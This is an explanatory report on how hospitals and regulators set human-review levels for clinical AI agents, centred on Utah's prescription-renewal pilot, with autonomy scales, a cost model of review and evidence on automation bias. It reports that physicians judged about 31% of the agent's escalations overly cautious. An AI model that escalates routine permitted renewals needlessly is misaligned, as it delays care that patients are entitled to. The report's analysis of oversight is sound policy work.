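# Setting authorisation levels for clinical AI agents by care setting and system maturity

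## What clinical AI agents do and what is being authorised

A clinical AI agent is software that pursues a clinical goal over several steps and can both give advice and act through health systems, for example by placing an order. Hospitals and regulators that allow such software into patient care have to decide how much human checking each action needs. A doctor might have to approve a prescription before it goes out, might look at it the next day, or might never see it. An agent's authorisation level is its permission to act with a given amount of checking. The same agent can have different levels for different actions. For example, it may book appointments unsupervised but need a clinician's signature for every blood test.

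### Agents, risk scores, alerts and chatbots

A clinical AI agent can carry out a series of steps towards a goal, whereas risk scores, rule-based alerts and chatbots leave the next step to someone else. For example, a patient might take lisinopril for high blood pressure, and the drug can raise potassium in the blood. A risk score estimates the patient's risk at one moment, perhaps a 12% chance of kidney injury this year. A rule-based alert fires when a value crosses a fixed threshold, such as the top of the normal range for potassium. A chatbot built on a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) can answer if the patient asks what the drug does. An agent with the goal of keeping this patient safely on treatment could look up the last potassium result, find that it is a year old, order a new test, read the result, and then renew the drug or pass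 the case to a doctor.

*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) makes similar distinctions. It says that predictive models do not keep an up-to-date picture of the patient or initiate actions, while chatbots lack lasting goals and the authority to act. Under its definition, an agent must take in clinical data continuously, reason under uncertainty, plan and carry out (or propose) steps within set limits, and learn from feedback.

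Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, their review of 223 studies. They counted a system as an agent if it had any one of several features: a loop in which early results change later steps, calls to outside tools or databases, memory of where the task stands, or delegation among several modules. A language model that answers a single medical question does not qualify. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent from the model inside it. They also exclude older autonomous devices, such as one that detects diabetic eye disease in primary care, because those devices follow a fixed path to a single diagnosis.

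Whether some systems count as agents depends on the definition. Software that renews prescriptions starts work when a patient asks, so it does not take in data continuously and would not meet the strictest definition. It does meet the looser ones, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes one such system as an autonomous agent. This report also counts it as an agent because it can send an order, which needs authorising.

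*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) defines an agent as workflow support with limited autonomy and explicit clinical approval for high-impact decisions. This definition settles in advance how much approval an agent needs, which is the question in dispute, though it may well be sound policy. The paper's distinction between recommending an action and executing it is more useful. In the applications it describes, agents gather information and do preparatory work, and humans make the final decision.

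### One prescription renewal, step by step

Utah has let the company Doctronic pilot an agent that renews prescriptions, under one of the state's staged approvals for AI prescribing. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the aim as automating routine, guideline-based renewals. The agent handles 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The lisinopril patient's request would run roughly as follows.

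According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, patients confirm that they are physically in the state, and the AI agent then reviews their prescription history. A prescription history contains much less than a full health record. It would show the drug and the dose but might not show the last potassium result.

The patient then picks the drug from a list of earlier prescriptions and answers clinical questions about it, as Semafor described in *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026). In a joint letter to the chair of Utah's medical licensing board, the American College of Physicians listed what a renewal decision may have to take into account: new symptoms, laboratory monitoring, other illnesses, drug interactions, missed doses, side effects, and changes in the patient's condition or treatment goals. A patient can report a cough or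 a missed week of tablets, but a potassium level has to come from a laboratory. The College also pointed out that a refill request sometimes reveals a worsening illness, and it objects to any system that approves renewals without a physician's review at the time.

The agent then decides whether to renew or to escalate, which means handing the case to a human instead of acting. In the Utah pilot, the triggers for escalation include complications and a need for new laboratory work, so a missing potassium result should send the case to a physician if the agent detects that it is missing.

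If the decision is to renew, the order goes to a pharmacy. This is the first step where the agent changes what the patient will take, rather than only handling information.

Follow-up is the last step, and in Utah much of it is reporting. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to send the state monthly figures on accepted and denied requests, along with information about complaints. Doctronic must also report any adverse health outcome of a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". It may not become aware of some outcomes, because potassium, for example, can rise without symptoms, and a patient who feels well does not complain.

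A human can step in at every one of these points, but the later the step, the less is left to prevent.

| Step | Who can intervene, and how | What the intervention can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Clinic staff add or correct information | A decision based on an incomplete history |
| Questioning the patient | A clinician takes over the conversation | A missed symptom or a misunderstood answer |
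| Deciding | A clinician approves, changes or refuses the renewal | A wrong order leaving the system |
| Sending the order | A pharmacist queries or holds the prescription | The patient receiving the drug |
| Following up | A clinician reviews the case and contacts the patient | Further doses, but not those already taken |

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that in the pilot's first phase a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This approval is the main check, and the pharmacist is a further one. Drug Topics (2026), a trade magazine for pharmacists, described pharmacists as central to the new workflow. But a pharmacist who sees only the finished prescription has less information than a physician who can read the patient's answers.

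### The four parts of an authorisation level

An authorisation level permits one version of an agent to perform one type of action in one setting, and specifies what human approval or review the action needs. A complete entry in a hospital's register might say that version 2.1 of the renewal agent may renew existing blood-pressure prescriptions for adult outpatients in stable condition once a physician has approved the case. An entry that omits any of these parts permits uses that nobody has examined.

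The definition should include the software version because software changes after a hospital has adopted it. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it received when first adopted, as TechTarget reported. The problem is harder with agents that learn. Thongprayoon and colleagues include learning from clinicians' overrides in their definition of an agent, and they allow for this to happen through supervised updates. Without such control, last month's test results would apply to an earlier version of the software. Dinc and Ardic object to continuous adaptation without oversight because it makes results harder to reproduce and makes it less clear who is accountable.

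The type of action authorised also has to be narrow. Utah officials told the licensing board that Doctronic's system may not handle controlled substances, modify treatment plans or start new prescriptions. The agent may therefore continue the lisinopril patient's current dose but not double it, even though both orders could pass through the same software to the same pharmacy.

Care setting means where patients receive care and under what conditions: how ill they are, how closely staff monitor them and who is available. Renewing lisinopril is routine for a stable outpatient but can harm an inpatient whose kidneys have begun to fail since the morning.

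When people talk about an agent's autonomy, they usually mean what human review is required. The requirement can be a signature on each case, a later check of all or some cases, or no routine review. How much review is enough also depends on institutional governance and system maturity. Institutional governance is an organisation's working ability to approve, monitor, correct and stop an AI system. System maturity is how much relevant evidence there is that this version of the agent performs this action safely in use.

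### Capability, access, clearance and escalation

An agent's ability to do something is a poor guide to whether it is allowed to do it. Richard Zane, chief medical and innovation officer of the Colorado health system UCHealth, told Becker's for *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026) that AI there can strongly recommend and prebuild an order, but a clinician must click "accept". He attributed this limit to regulation, liability and culture rather than to what the models can do. Research on medical agents gives another reason not to infer permission from ability. Fan and colleagues mapped 557 studies and used separate scales for how many agent-like functions a system had and how close its testing had come to routine care. Public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data and small expert evaluations dominated the evidence. A system can therefore have many agent-like functions but very little testing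 in conditions close to routine care.

Technical access is what the agent's login allows it to reach. UCHealth gives its agents no access to ordering, so its access settings enforce the authorisation. Access can also exceed authorisation, since an agent with a nurse's login could in principle do anything that login allows, even if hospital policy forbids it. Lee Schwamm, chief digital health officer of Yale New Haven Health, has named breaches of role-based access controls as one of the security concerns about agents. An agent can also be authorised to act but have access to too little information. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asked whether the state should make access to the patient's existing electronic health record a condition of the renewals.

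A regulator's clearance is a judgement about a product, or about what the law allows, and the Utah case shows how greatly it can differ from permission to act. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that state and federal law technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates drugs and medical devices, signalled that it did not plan to intervene, which is not the same as clearing a device. Under its agreement with Doctronic, Utah grants only regulatory relief, without endorsing or approving the technology, and the company remains responsible for any permits that federal agencies require. Even clearance would not have settled whether the product could act on its own, because a hospital can buy a cleared product and still require a physician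 to approve each of its actions.

The escalation threshold is the easiest of these to mistake for an authorisation level, because both determine which cases a human sees. The threshold may be a confidence score below which the agent stops, or a rule such as "no recent laboratory result". It catches only the cases that the agent flags, whereas required human review also covers those in which the agent was wrong despite high confidence.

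Early figures from Utah show why it matters whether a physician reviews each renewal. TechTarget reported that Doctronic's agent escalated 28% of cases in the first five months, and that physicians judged 31% of those escalations, or about 9 in every 100 requests, overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare for *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. As long as a physician approves every renewal, this adds little risk, because a doctor still sees those 9 requests, now as proposed renewals. If the agent acted without review, the same change would send out those prescriptions without any clinician having seen them. An agent with a retuned threshold is therefore better treated as a new version, with its own authorisation.

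### Agents in health care in late 2026

Agents do far more administrative work than clinical work. HIT Consultant's *KLAS Releases 2025 Healthcare AI Update* (2025) reports that at the end of 2025 KLAS Research, a firm that studies health-care technology, found only one organisation using agentic AI among those it interviewed. Early in 2026, executives described wider use in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents*. At Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals, one agent had sorted more than 150,000 computer-support incidents in five months, and others cancelled, rescheduled and confirmed appointments. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless KLAS defined agents narrowly, but both put clinical uses well behind administrative ones.

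Some agents fall between the two. HonorHealth in Arizona has used them for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but has not yet extended them beyond the departments involved. The American Medical Association reported on an agent that contacts patients about upcoming colonoscopies and reduced no-shows and cancellations by 40% in 30 days. These uses affect care, but the agents do not choose treatments.

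The health systems that have described their rules require a clinician to approve clinical actions before they are carried out. At UCHealth, humans sign every order and note. Yale New Haven authorises by type of action. It requires a human in the loop for all clinical decision and diagnostic support, but is prepared to let administrative agents run on their own, with periodic audits, once they have beaten set benchmarks. Mass General Brigham said early in the year that it had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. This evidence comes from executives at a handful of mostly large organisations and includes no counts of orders, so "most clinical actions still need approval" is a fair reading of stated policy rather than a measurement.

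Drafting is the more common pattern. In a survey covered by HealthLeaders, physicians reported an average of 2.3 uses of AI in 2026, up from 1.1 three years earlier. The most frequent uses were documentation and summaries of medical research. At Providence, a system of 51 hospitals, staff accepted 84% of AI drafts across 14 workflows in the first week after an upgrade of their Epic record software, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Providence's AI tools hit 84% draft acceptance rate after Epic upgrade*. That figure shows that staff used the drafts, but it doesn't measure how carefully they read them first.

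Vendors are still moving towards agents that act. Epic was exploring agents for routine visits in October 2026, according to *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026). In the same month, *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reported the uses of AI that technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere still refused. By November, CVS Health, Cigna and two makers of clinical software, Abridge and Ambience, were working with OpenAI on agents that operate record systems and insurers' websites, according to *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026). The agents' tasks include referrals and prior authorisations, the approvals insurers require before they pay for a treatment.

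Utah's renewal agent is eventually meant to go further than any of these, by sending prescriptions without a physician approving each one. It was not yet doing so seven months into the pilot. "Right now it's still humans in the loop," Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare.

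## The levels, from silent running to unreviewed action

Hospitals have no standard scale for how much checking a clinical agent's action needs, so this report uses the six working levels below. They run from Level 0, where the agent cannot affect care, to Level 5, where it acts and no clinician routinely reviews individual cases. The last column applies each level to the lisinopril renewal, using invented figures.

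| Level | Who acts | Who checks, and when | The lisinopril renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, silent running | Clinicians, who cannot see the agent's output | Evaluators compare the hidden output with the care given | The agent logs "renew", and the doctor decides without seeing it |
| 1, advice or draft | A clinician | The same clinician, while using the advice or draft | The agent drafts the prescription, and the doctor sends it |
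| 2, approval before action | The agent | A clinician, before each action | The doctor approves the case, and the agent sends the order |
| 3, review after action | The agent | A clinician, on every case within a set time | The order goes out at once, and a doctor reads the case by the next day |
| 4, sampled review | The agent | Clinicians, on a sample of cases and all escalated ones | A doctor reads one renewal in 20, plus every case the agent hands over |
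| 5, outcome monitoring only | The agent | Nobody routinely checks cases; the organisation watches overall results and incidents | The clinic tracks how many renewal patients develop high potassium |

A doctor decides every case at Levels 1 and 2, but at Level 2 the agent needs write access to the ordering system, and a fault could make it send something other than what the doctor approved. Level 3 is a larger change because a wrong prescription can reach the pharmacy before any clinician has seen it. At Level 4, some patients receive drugs on orders that no clinician ever reads. At Level 5, a bad renewal is detected only if it causes a reported incident or if similar errors are common enough to shift the totals.

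Level 0 exists to produce evidence. The doctor cannot see the agent's answer, so the doctor's own decision is an independent comparison.

Only review by a clinician counts towards Levels 2 to 4. A second program that screens orders for drug interactions may make the agent safer, but it doesn't change the level. Xu and colleagues describe an "execute-with-gates" arrangement in which rule-based checks screen the agent's actions and a human authorises only the high-risk ones. This counts as two authorisations on the working scale, Level 2 for the high-risk actions and Level 3 or above for the others.

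*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to use an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, instead of setting its level of autonomy once.

### Four published scales

*Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) defines five levels by analogy with self-driving cars. Level 0 is standard care without AI, and at Level 4 the AI changes drug doses with no human backup. In one Level 2 example, a prototype in the operating theatre adjusts the flow of a sedative or blood-pressure drug while an anaesthetist watches and can take over at any moment.

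The American Medical Association (AMA) wrote its scale, *CPT Appendix S*, for billing. The scale guides the wording of the Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes that American clinicians use to report their services, and it classifies software by its output. Assistive software presents relevant data without drawing a conclusion. Augmentative software derives a new measure, such as a risk score, that helps a clinician manage the patient. Autonomous software interprets the data itself, and has three sub-levels based on how its recommendation takes effect. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the panel revised the definitions in May 2026 and had by then accepted 43 codes classified this way.

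The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) published a four-level scale for autonomous prescribing in *Clinical AI* (2026), its report on a workshop it held in Washington in November 2025. The scale's examples all concern high blood pressure. PHTI placed most commercial products at Levels 1 and 2, found Level 3 limited in practice, and called Level 4 hypothetical.

*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) proposes levels from 0, where the dentist has full control, to 5, a largely theoretical unit that diagnoses and treats without real-time supervision. Shujaat describes the framework as conceptual and not yet empirically validated.

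The table matches each published level with the nearest working level. Several of the matches are loose.

| Working level | Festor and colleagues | AMA | PHTI | Shujaat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, silent running | None | None | None | A recommended test stage, but not a level |
| 1, advice or draft | 1: clinicians can see a recommendation | Assistive, augmentative and autonomous I | 1: the device displays trends | 1 and 2: assistance and advice |
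| 2, approval before action | None | Autonomous I, if the software carries out what the clinician accepts | 2: a clinician must approve each recommended change | 3: the system acts after a clinician starts it, with override |
| 3, review after action | Nearest is 2: doctors check continually as the AI changes doses | Autonomous II, if a clinician must review every case | None | None |
| 4, sampled review | Nearest is 3: the AI asks for help when uncertain | Autonomous III: clinicians review performance, typically over several interventions | Nearest is 3: clinicians step in only past safety thresholds | 4: checkpoints, escalation and audit logs |
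| 5, outcome monitoring only | 4: no human backup | None | 4: no clinician oversight | 5: institutional oversight after the event |

Where a published scale has a bottom level, that level means no AI is acting or advising, so silent running does not fit on the scale. The match at Level 4 is also weaker than it appears. Festor and colleagues' Level 3 depends on the AI detecting that a case is beyond its competence, and PHTI's depends on a reading crossing a threshold. Neither requires anyone to read cases that raised no alarm, so working Level 4 includes a sample of them.

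Level numbers also cause confusion because their meaning depends on the scale. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, a 2025 survey, a Level 3 agent may only draft and queue actions, which a clinician must review before they are carried out. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), Zhu, Tian and colleagues use Level 3 for an agent that runs whole clinical workflows with minimal human oversight, which they say no current system fully does. A hospital therefore cannot tell much about a product a vendor calls "Level 3" without knowing which scale the vendor means.

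### What a single number hides

Even on an agreed scale, a single level tends to combine four separate facts: how much the software can do without help, who has authority to decide, when a human reviews the decision, and who is responsible if the decision causes harm.

An AI system's technical independence is separate from its authority over treatment. The AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), the wording in force before the revision, gave retinal imaging as a case of autonomous AI. Such software interprets the image without a physician, but it doesn't treat anyone. A program that renewed every prescription less than a year old would need almost no technical sophistication, yet it would have more authority over what patients take. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, also separate autonomy from capability, and define their levels by the user's role, from operator through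 collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.

A scale that groups different safeguards together obscures when review happens. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets levels by how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume. At its third level, an action must have human approval, be reversible, or include some way to limit the damage. Approval can stop a wrong prescription before it is issued, whereas the ability to cancel it later helps only if somebody notices the mistake.

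Festor and colleagues put the final decision and the burden of responsibility in one column of their table, assigning both to the human up to Level 2 and to the AI from Level 3. But a patient cannot sue a program and a licensing board cannot discipline one, so responsibility has to rest with a clinician, a hospital or a company. Shujaat moves it from the clinician towards the institution as autonomy rises, which is more workable but still relies on an assumption about how courts and employers will behave. Health professionals interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* thought instead that AI might take over tasks while they remained responsible for monitoring it and dealing with the consequences.

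Some scales also build the type of action into the level. PHTI's example software displays readings at Level 1, recommends a dose change at Level 2, changes the dose at Level 3 and starts prescriptions at Level 4. An agent that renewed lisinopril at the same dose without oversight would belong at Level 4 for its supervision, although renewing a prescription is a milder action than changing a dose at Level 3. Shujaat's checklist similarly pairs higher levels with less reversible failures. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action that does not depend on who authorises it, which seems right. Dental check-ups that an agent books without oversight can still be cancelled. Shujaat partly accepts the point, noting that clinical risk does not always rise with autonomy.

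Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of clinical robots, propose reporting autonomy on four linked dimensions so that a single label does not hide these differences:

- what the robot can sense, plan or carry out;
- what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain;
- how far the work can proceed without continuous human input;
- who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, overrides the system and remains accountable.

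In the first phase of Utah's pilot, the renewal agent can question patients and prepare orders (the first dimension), and it recommends renewal or escalation (the second). It works alone from the patient's request to the proposed order (the third), and a physician approves each case (the fourth). The proposal is clearly better than a single number, but its last dimension still combines approval and accountability. A hospital would do better to list these separately in its register and use Levels 0 to 5 only for the review that each action needs.

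Wu and colleagues also want autonomy assessed task by task, as does Shujaat. In Shujaat's example of a dental implant system, one module marks the anatomy on a scan for the dentist to confirm, which is Level 2 on the dental scale. Another guides the drill along a path the dentist has approved, which is Level 3. A single level for the whole product would either overstate what the first module may do or understate the supervision the second needs.

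### Delegated autonomy

A task can be divided further by case. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose that software act alone on a defined subset of cases and support a clinician on others. Each case follows one of three routes: the software's result is final, the software makes no prediction and a clinician handles the case, or a clinician decides after seeing the software's prediction and the reasons for it.

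The developers and clinicians set the criteria for these routes in advance. They begin by asking whether the task suits delegation at all. Jia and colleagues think that reading images generally does, because it depends less on context than intensive care, where patients vary greatly and treatment needs adjusting in real time. The team then specifies which inputs the software accepts, which outputs it can give and which patients it covers. After that, it considers five factors together:

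- **Clinical context:** does the patient's history or another test result contain something the software cannot take into account?
- **Criticality:** how much would a particular output affect the patient's care?
- **Confidence:** has a validation study shown that the software's confidence score tracks its accuracy?
- **Software failures:** are there kinds of case that the software is known to get wrong, and that should go to a clinician?
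- **Human failures:** are there kinds of case that clinicians often get wrong, where the software could help?

Their worked example is COBIx, a tool that classifies digital slides of large-bowel biopsies from adults. The proposed workflow runs as follows.

1. A quality check sends a slide to a pathologist if it is out of focus or folded, contains tissue from outside the colon, or has too little tissue for a diagnosis.
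2. A pathologist also takes cases where the patient's history points to a condition that COBIx has not learned to detect. One is graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted cells attack the patient's body.
3. COBIx classifies each remaining slide as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal, according to whether there is a tumour-like growth and whether the case is urgent. It attaches a confidence score, and calibration should ensure that a score of 0.9 means it is right 90% of the time.
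4. If confidence is low, a pathologist reads the slide and can ask to see the prediction.
5. If COBIx is confident that the slide is abnormal, a pathologist reviews it with the software's support, and the classification helps to put urgent cases first.
6. If COBIx is confident that the slide is normal, the workflow compares this with the endoscopy report, which describes what the doctor saw through the camera when taking the biopsy. If the endoscopy was normal too, COBIx could issue the report without a pathologist. If it was abnormal, a pathologist must review the case.

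The comparison with the endoscopy is the most useful part of the design. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, as Jia and colleagues point out, so a high score alone is weak protection against a missed cancer. The endoscopy report comes from a different examination and can contradict the software even when its score is high. A renewal agent could apply the same idea by acting alone only when both the patient's answers and a recent laboratory result support continuing the drug.

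On the working scale, COBIx would need a separate authorisation for each route. Automatic normal reports would be at Level 4 if pathologists checked a sample and at Level 5 if they did not. Cases that a pathologist decides with COBIx's help would be at Level 1.

Some evidence supports dividing cases in this way. Jia and colleagues cite a retrospective breast-screening study in which a similar scheme improved sensitivity (the share of cancers found) by 2.6% and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) by 1.0%, compared with radiologists working unaided. They propose a design for COBIx but report no results from using it. Two of them co-founded and hold shares in Histofy, which develops AI for pathology.

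The saving in labour may be modest. Large-bowel biopsies make up about 10% of laboratories' tissue requests, and 30–40% of these biopsies are normal, so automatic reports could cover at most 3–4% of all requests. Jia and colleagues warn that normal biopsies are probably the cases pathologists already finish fastest. They also worry about training, because pathologists who rarely see normal tissue may start to find disease where there is none.

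### An order that goes through unless someone vetoes it

Suppose the renewal agent queues an order, alerts the doctor on duty and sends the order to the pharmacy after an hour unless the doctor cancels it. This looks like Level 2, since the doctor can stop the order before it takes effect. The AMA puts such arrangements in a separate category, autonomous Level II, where the software must allow "a reasonable opportunity to negate the impending action prior to implementation". The 2025 wording referred only to an alert or opportunity for override, without requiring that either come before the action.

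A veto window does not meet Level 2 on the working scale, because Level 2 requires a clinician to approve each case and a veto window lets an order go out when no one responds. If the doctor is resuscitating another patient and doesn't read the alert, the prescription goes out anyway. If the doctor gets 100 alerts in a night and has time to open only 60, 40 orders would go out without anyone having seen them.

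The order's actual level depends on what the hospital requires besides the alert. If a clinician must review every case by a fixed time, and someone follows up any cases left unopened, the order is at Level 3, and some reviews will happen early enough to prevent harm. If clinicians don't have to respond to alerts, the order is at Level 4 when they later read a sample and all escalated cases, and at Level 5 when the hospital monitors only overall results. If the default is reversed, so that the order lapses after an hour unless a doctor approves it, the order is at Level 2, even though the doctor may see the same screen.

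What counts as a reasonable opportunity to veto an action also varies. An hour is probably generous for a repeat prescription if a doctor is free to review it, but not if the clinic is closed. For a drug that a deteriorating patient needs within minutes, waiting an hour would be dangerous. Anyone who authorises an agent to act unless vetoed therefore has to name who receives the alert, confirm that this person is on duty, and specify what happens if they do not respond.

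### A draft that clinicians sign unread

The opposite problem arises when a hospital requires approval but clinicians give it without looking. An agent drafts prescription renewals, and a doctor, who must sign each one, signs nearly all of them within a second or two. The hospital's register lists the agent at Level 1 if the doctor then sends the prescription, or at Level 2 if the agent sends it.

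The register records the permission correctly but overstates the protection patients are getting, which for most of these cases is close to none. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* requires a clinician's independent review before a queued order goes ahead, so a signature alone would not be enough. It also treats how clinicians review and sign off as something to evaluate in its own right. Automation bias makes careless signing more likely when the drafts are usually right.

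In one respect, this arrangement is worse than Level 5. An organisation that authorises Level 5 knows that nobody is reading the cases, so it monitors results and incidents. An organisation that believes its doctors are checking every draft may see no need for that monitoring. The doctor who signed may also be blamed for the software's error. Jia and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a clinician who absorbs all the liability for harm in which an AI system was a major cause. They are concerned about clinicians who understand too little of how the tool works to judge its output.

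Unread signatures also make the evidence for promotion unreliable. If doctors sign 99 of every 100 drafts without reading them, the agent appears to have a 99% agreement rate, but the figure measures only how often doctors sign. A hospital that discovers this can restore real review, for example by giving doctors fewer drafts and more time for each. It can also test the agent in silent running, where doctors have to reach their own decisions, and use the results to decide whether the action could safely go ahead with less review. Until it has done one of these, the hospital should not count the signatures as a safeguard.

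## When human approval reduces harm

Requiring a clinician to approve an agent's action protects patients only if the agent sometimes makes mistakes and the clinician catches some of them, which a clinician who signs drafts without reading them cannot do. The clinician must catch them early enough to prevent harm that a later check could not undo. The harm prevented must also outweigh the clinician's time and the delay.

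### A simple model

A short calculation shows how these conditions interact. It is an illustration with invented figures. Let

- e be the agent's error rate;
- s be the share of its errors that a reviewer catches;
- H be the harm an error does if nobody corrects it;
- r be the share of that harm still avoidable when review comes after the action;
- D be the cost of delay per case while the patient waits for approval.

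With no review, the expected harm per case is e × H. Approval before action (Level 2) removes the errors the reviewer catches but makes every patient wait, so the expected loss is e × (1 − s) × H + D. With review after action (Level 3) nobody waits, but a caught error has already done part of its harm, and the expected loss is e × H × (1 − s × r). Approval before action gives the smaller loss when

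e × s × (1 − r) × H > D

Reviewer time drops out because the model assumes that a review takes equally long before or after the action.

Suppose the agent errs in 2% of cases, each error does 100 units of harm, and reviewers catch 60% of errors. Suppose also that 80% of the harm is still avoidable at later review, and that waiting for approval does 0.5 units of harm per case. Prior approval then prevents an additional 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.24 units of harm per case. This is less than the harm from waiting, so later review is better. If none of the harm were avoidable at later review, prior approval would prevent 1.2 units per case and would be the better choice.

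| Arrangement | Expected loss per case, r = 80% | Expected loss per case, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Review after action | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| Approval before action | 1.30 | 1.30 |

With the other figures fixed, the two arrangements perform equally well when r is about 58%. Prior approval also compares better as the agent's error rate rises. Even with r at 80%, it is the better arrangement once the error rate passes 4.2%.

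The harm from waiting matters as much as the severity of the error. A patient who asks for more lisinopril two weeks before the tablets run out loses almost nothing by waiting a day. D is then close to zero, and prior approval is better even though a doctor could correct most wrong renewals the next day. A patient who has just taken the last tablet would miss doses during the same wait. All five values depend on the care setting as well as the software.

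### How many errors reviewers catch

Most of the evidence about when human approval reduces harm comes from experiments on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In these experiments, researchers give clinicians some incorrect AI advice and count how often the clinicians follow it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology with CORA, a system that searches medical literature and answers with citations. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

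The published counts also show that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 answers. In 44 of these, the physician was wrong before seeing CORA's answer and remained wrong afterwards. In 17, the physician gave up a correct answer. In the remaining 31, the physician kept a correct answer, a catch rate of 34%. Gaps in the physicians' own knowledge therefore let through more errors than automation bias did.

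Physicians were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong one. Among those who had started with the right answer, 23 of 25 kept it when they thought none of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer, but only 8 of 23 kept it when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that attaching a guideline reference to every order could make an agent's bad orders harder to catch.

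Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the investigators put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the three altered cases accounted for all of it, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average.

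Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

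Approving an agent's order is probably more like checking a drafted message than answering exam questions. Biro and colleagues gave physicians AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

Reviewers do much better when the mistake is obvious. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and an actor playing the nurse. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion.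 But the unsafe doses were extreme and the physicians were under no time pressure, so a subtler error on a busy ward would probably get through more often.

Catch rates are also high when reviewers already know what the output should contain. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician checking such a note usually remembers the consultation. The review adds that omissions may be harder to spot, because the reader has to recognise what is absent. A missing potassium result is one example.

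Across these studies, reviewers caught between a fifth and nearly nine tenths of errors. Much of this variation probably reflects how easily they could check the output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, says that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. It adds that showing the AI's reasons does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice.

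With r at 0 in the model, lowering s from 60% to CORA's 34% reduces the gain from prior approval from 1.2 to 0.68, which is still more than the 0.5 lost by waiting. At 20%, the gain is 0.4, which is less than that loss. If the errors are serious and irreversible, the hospital would do better to improve the review or keep the agent from taking that action than to drop the approval.

Better design can help reviewers catch more errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, who saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light rating derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the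 confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9.

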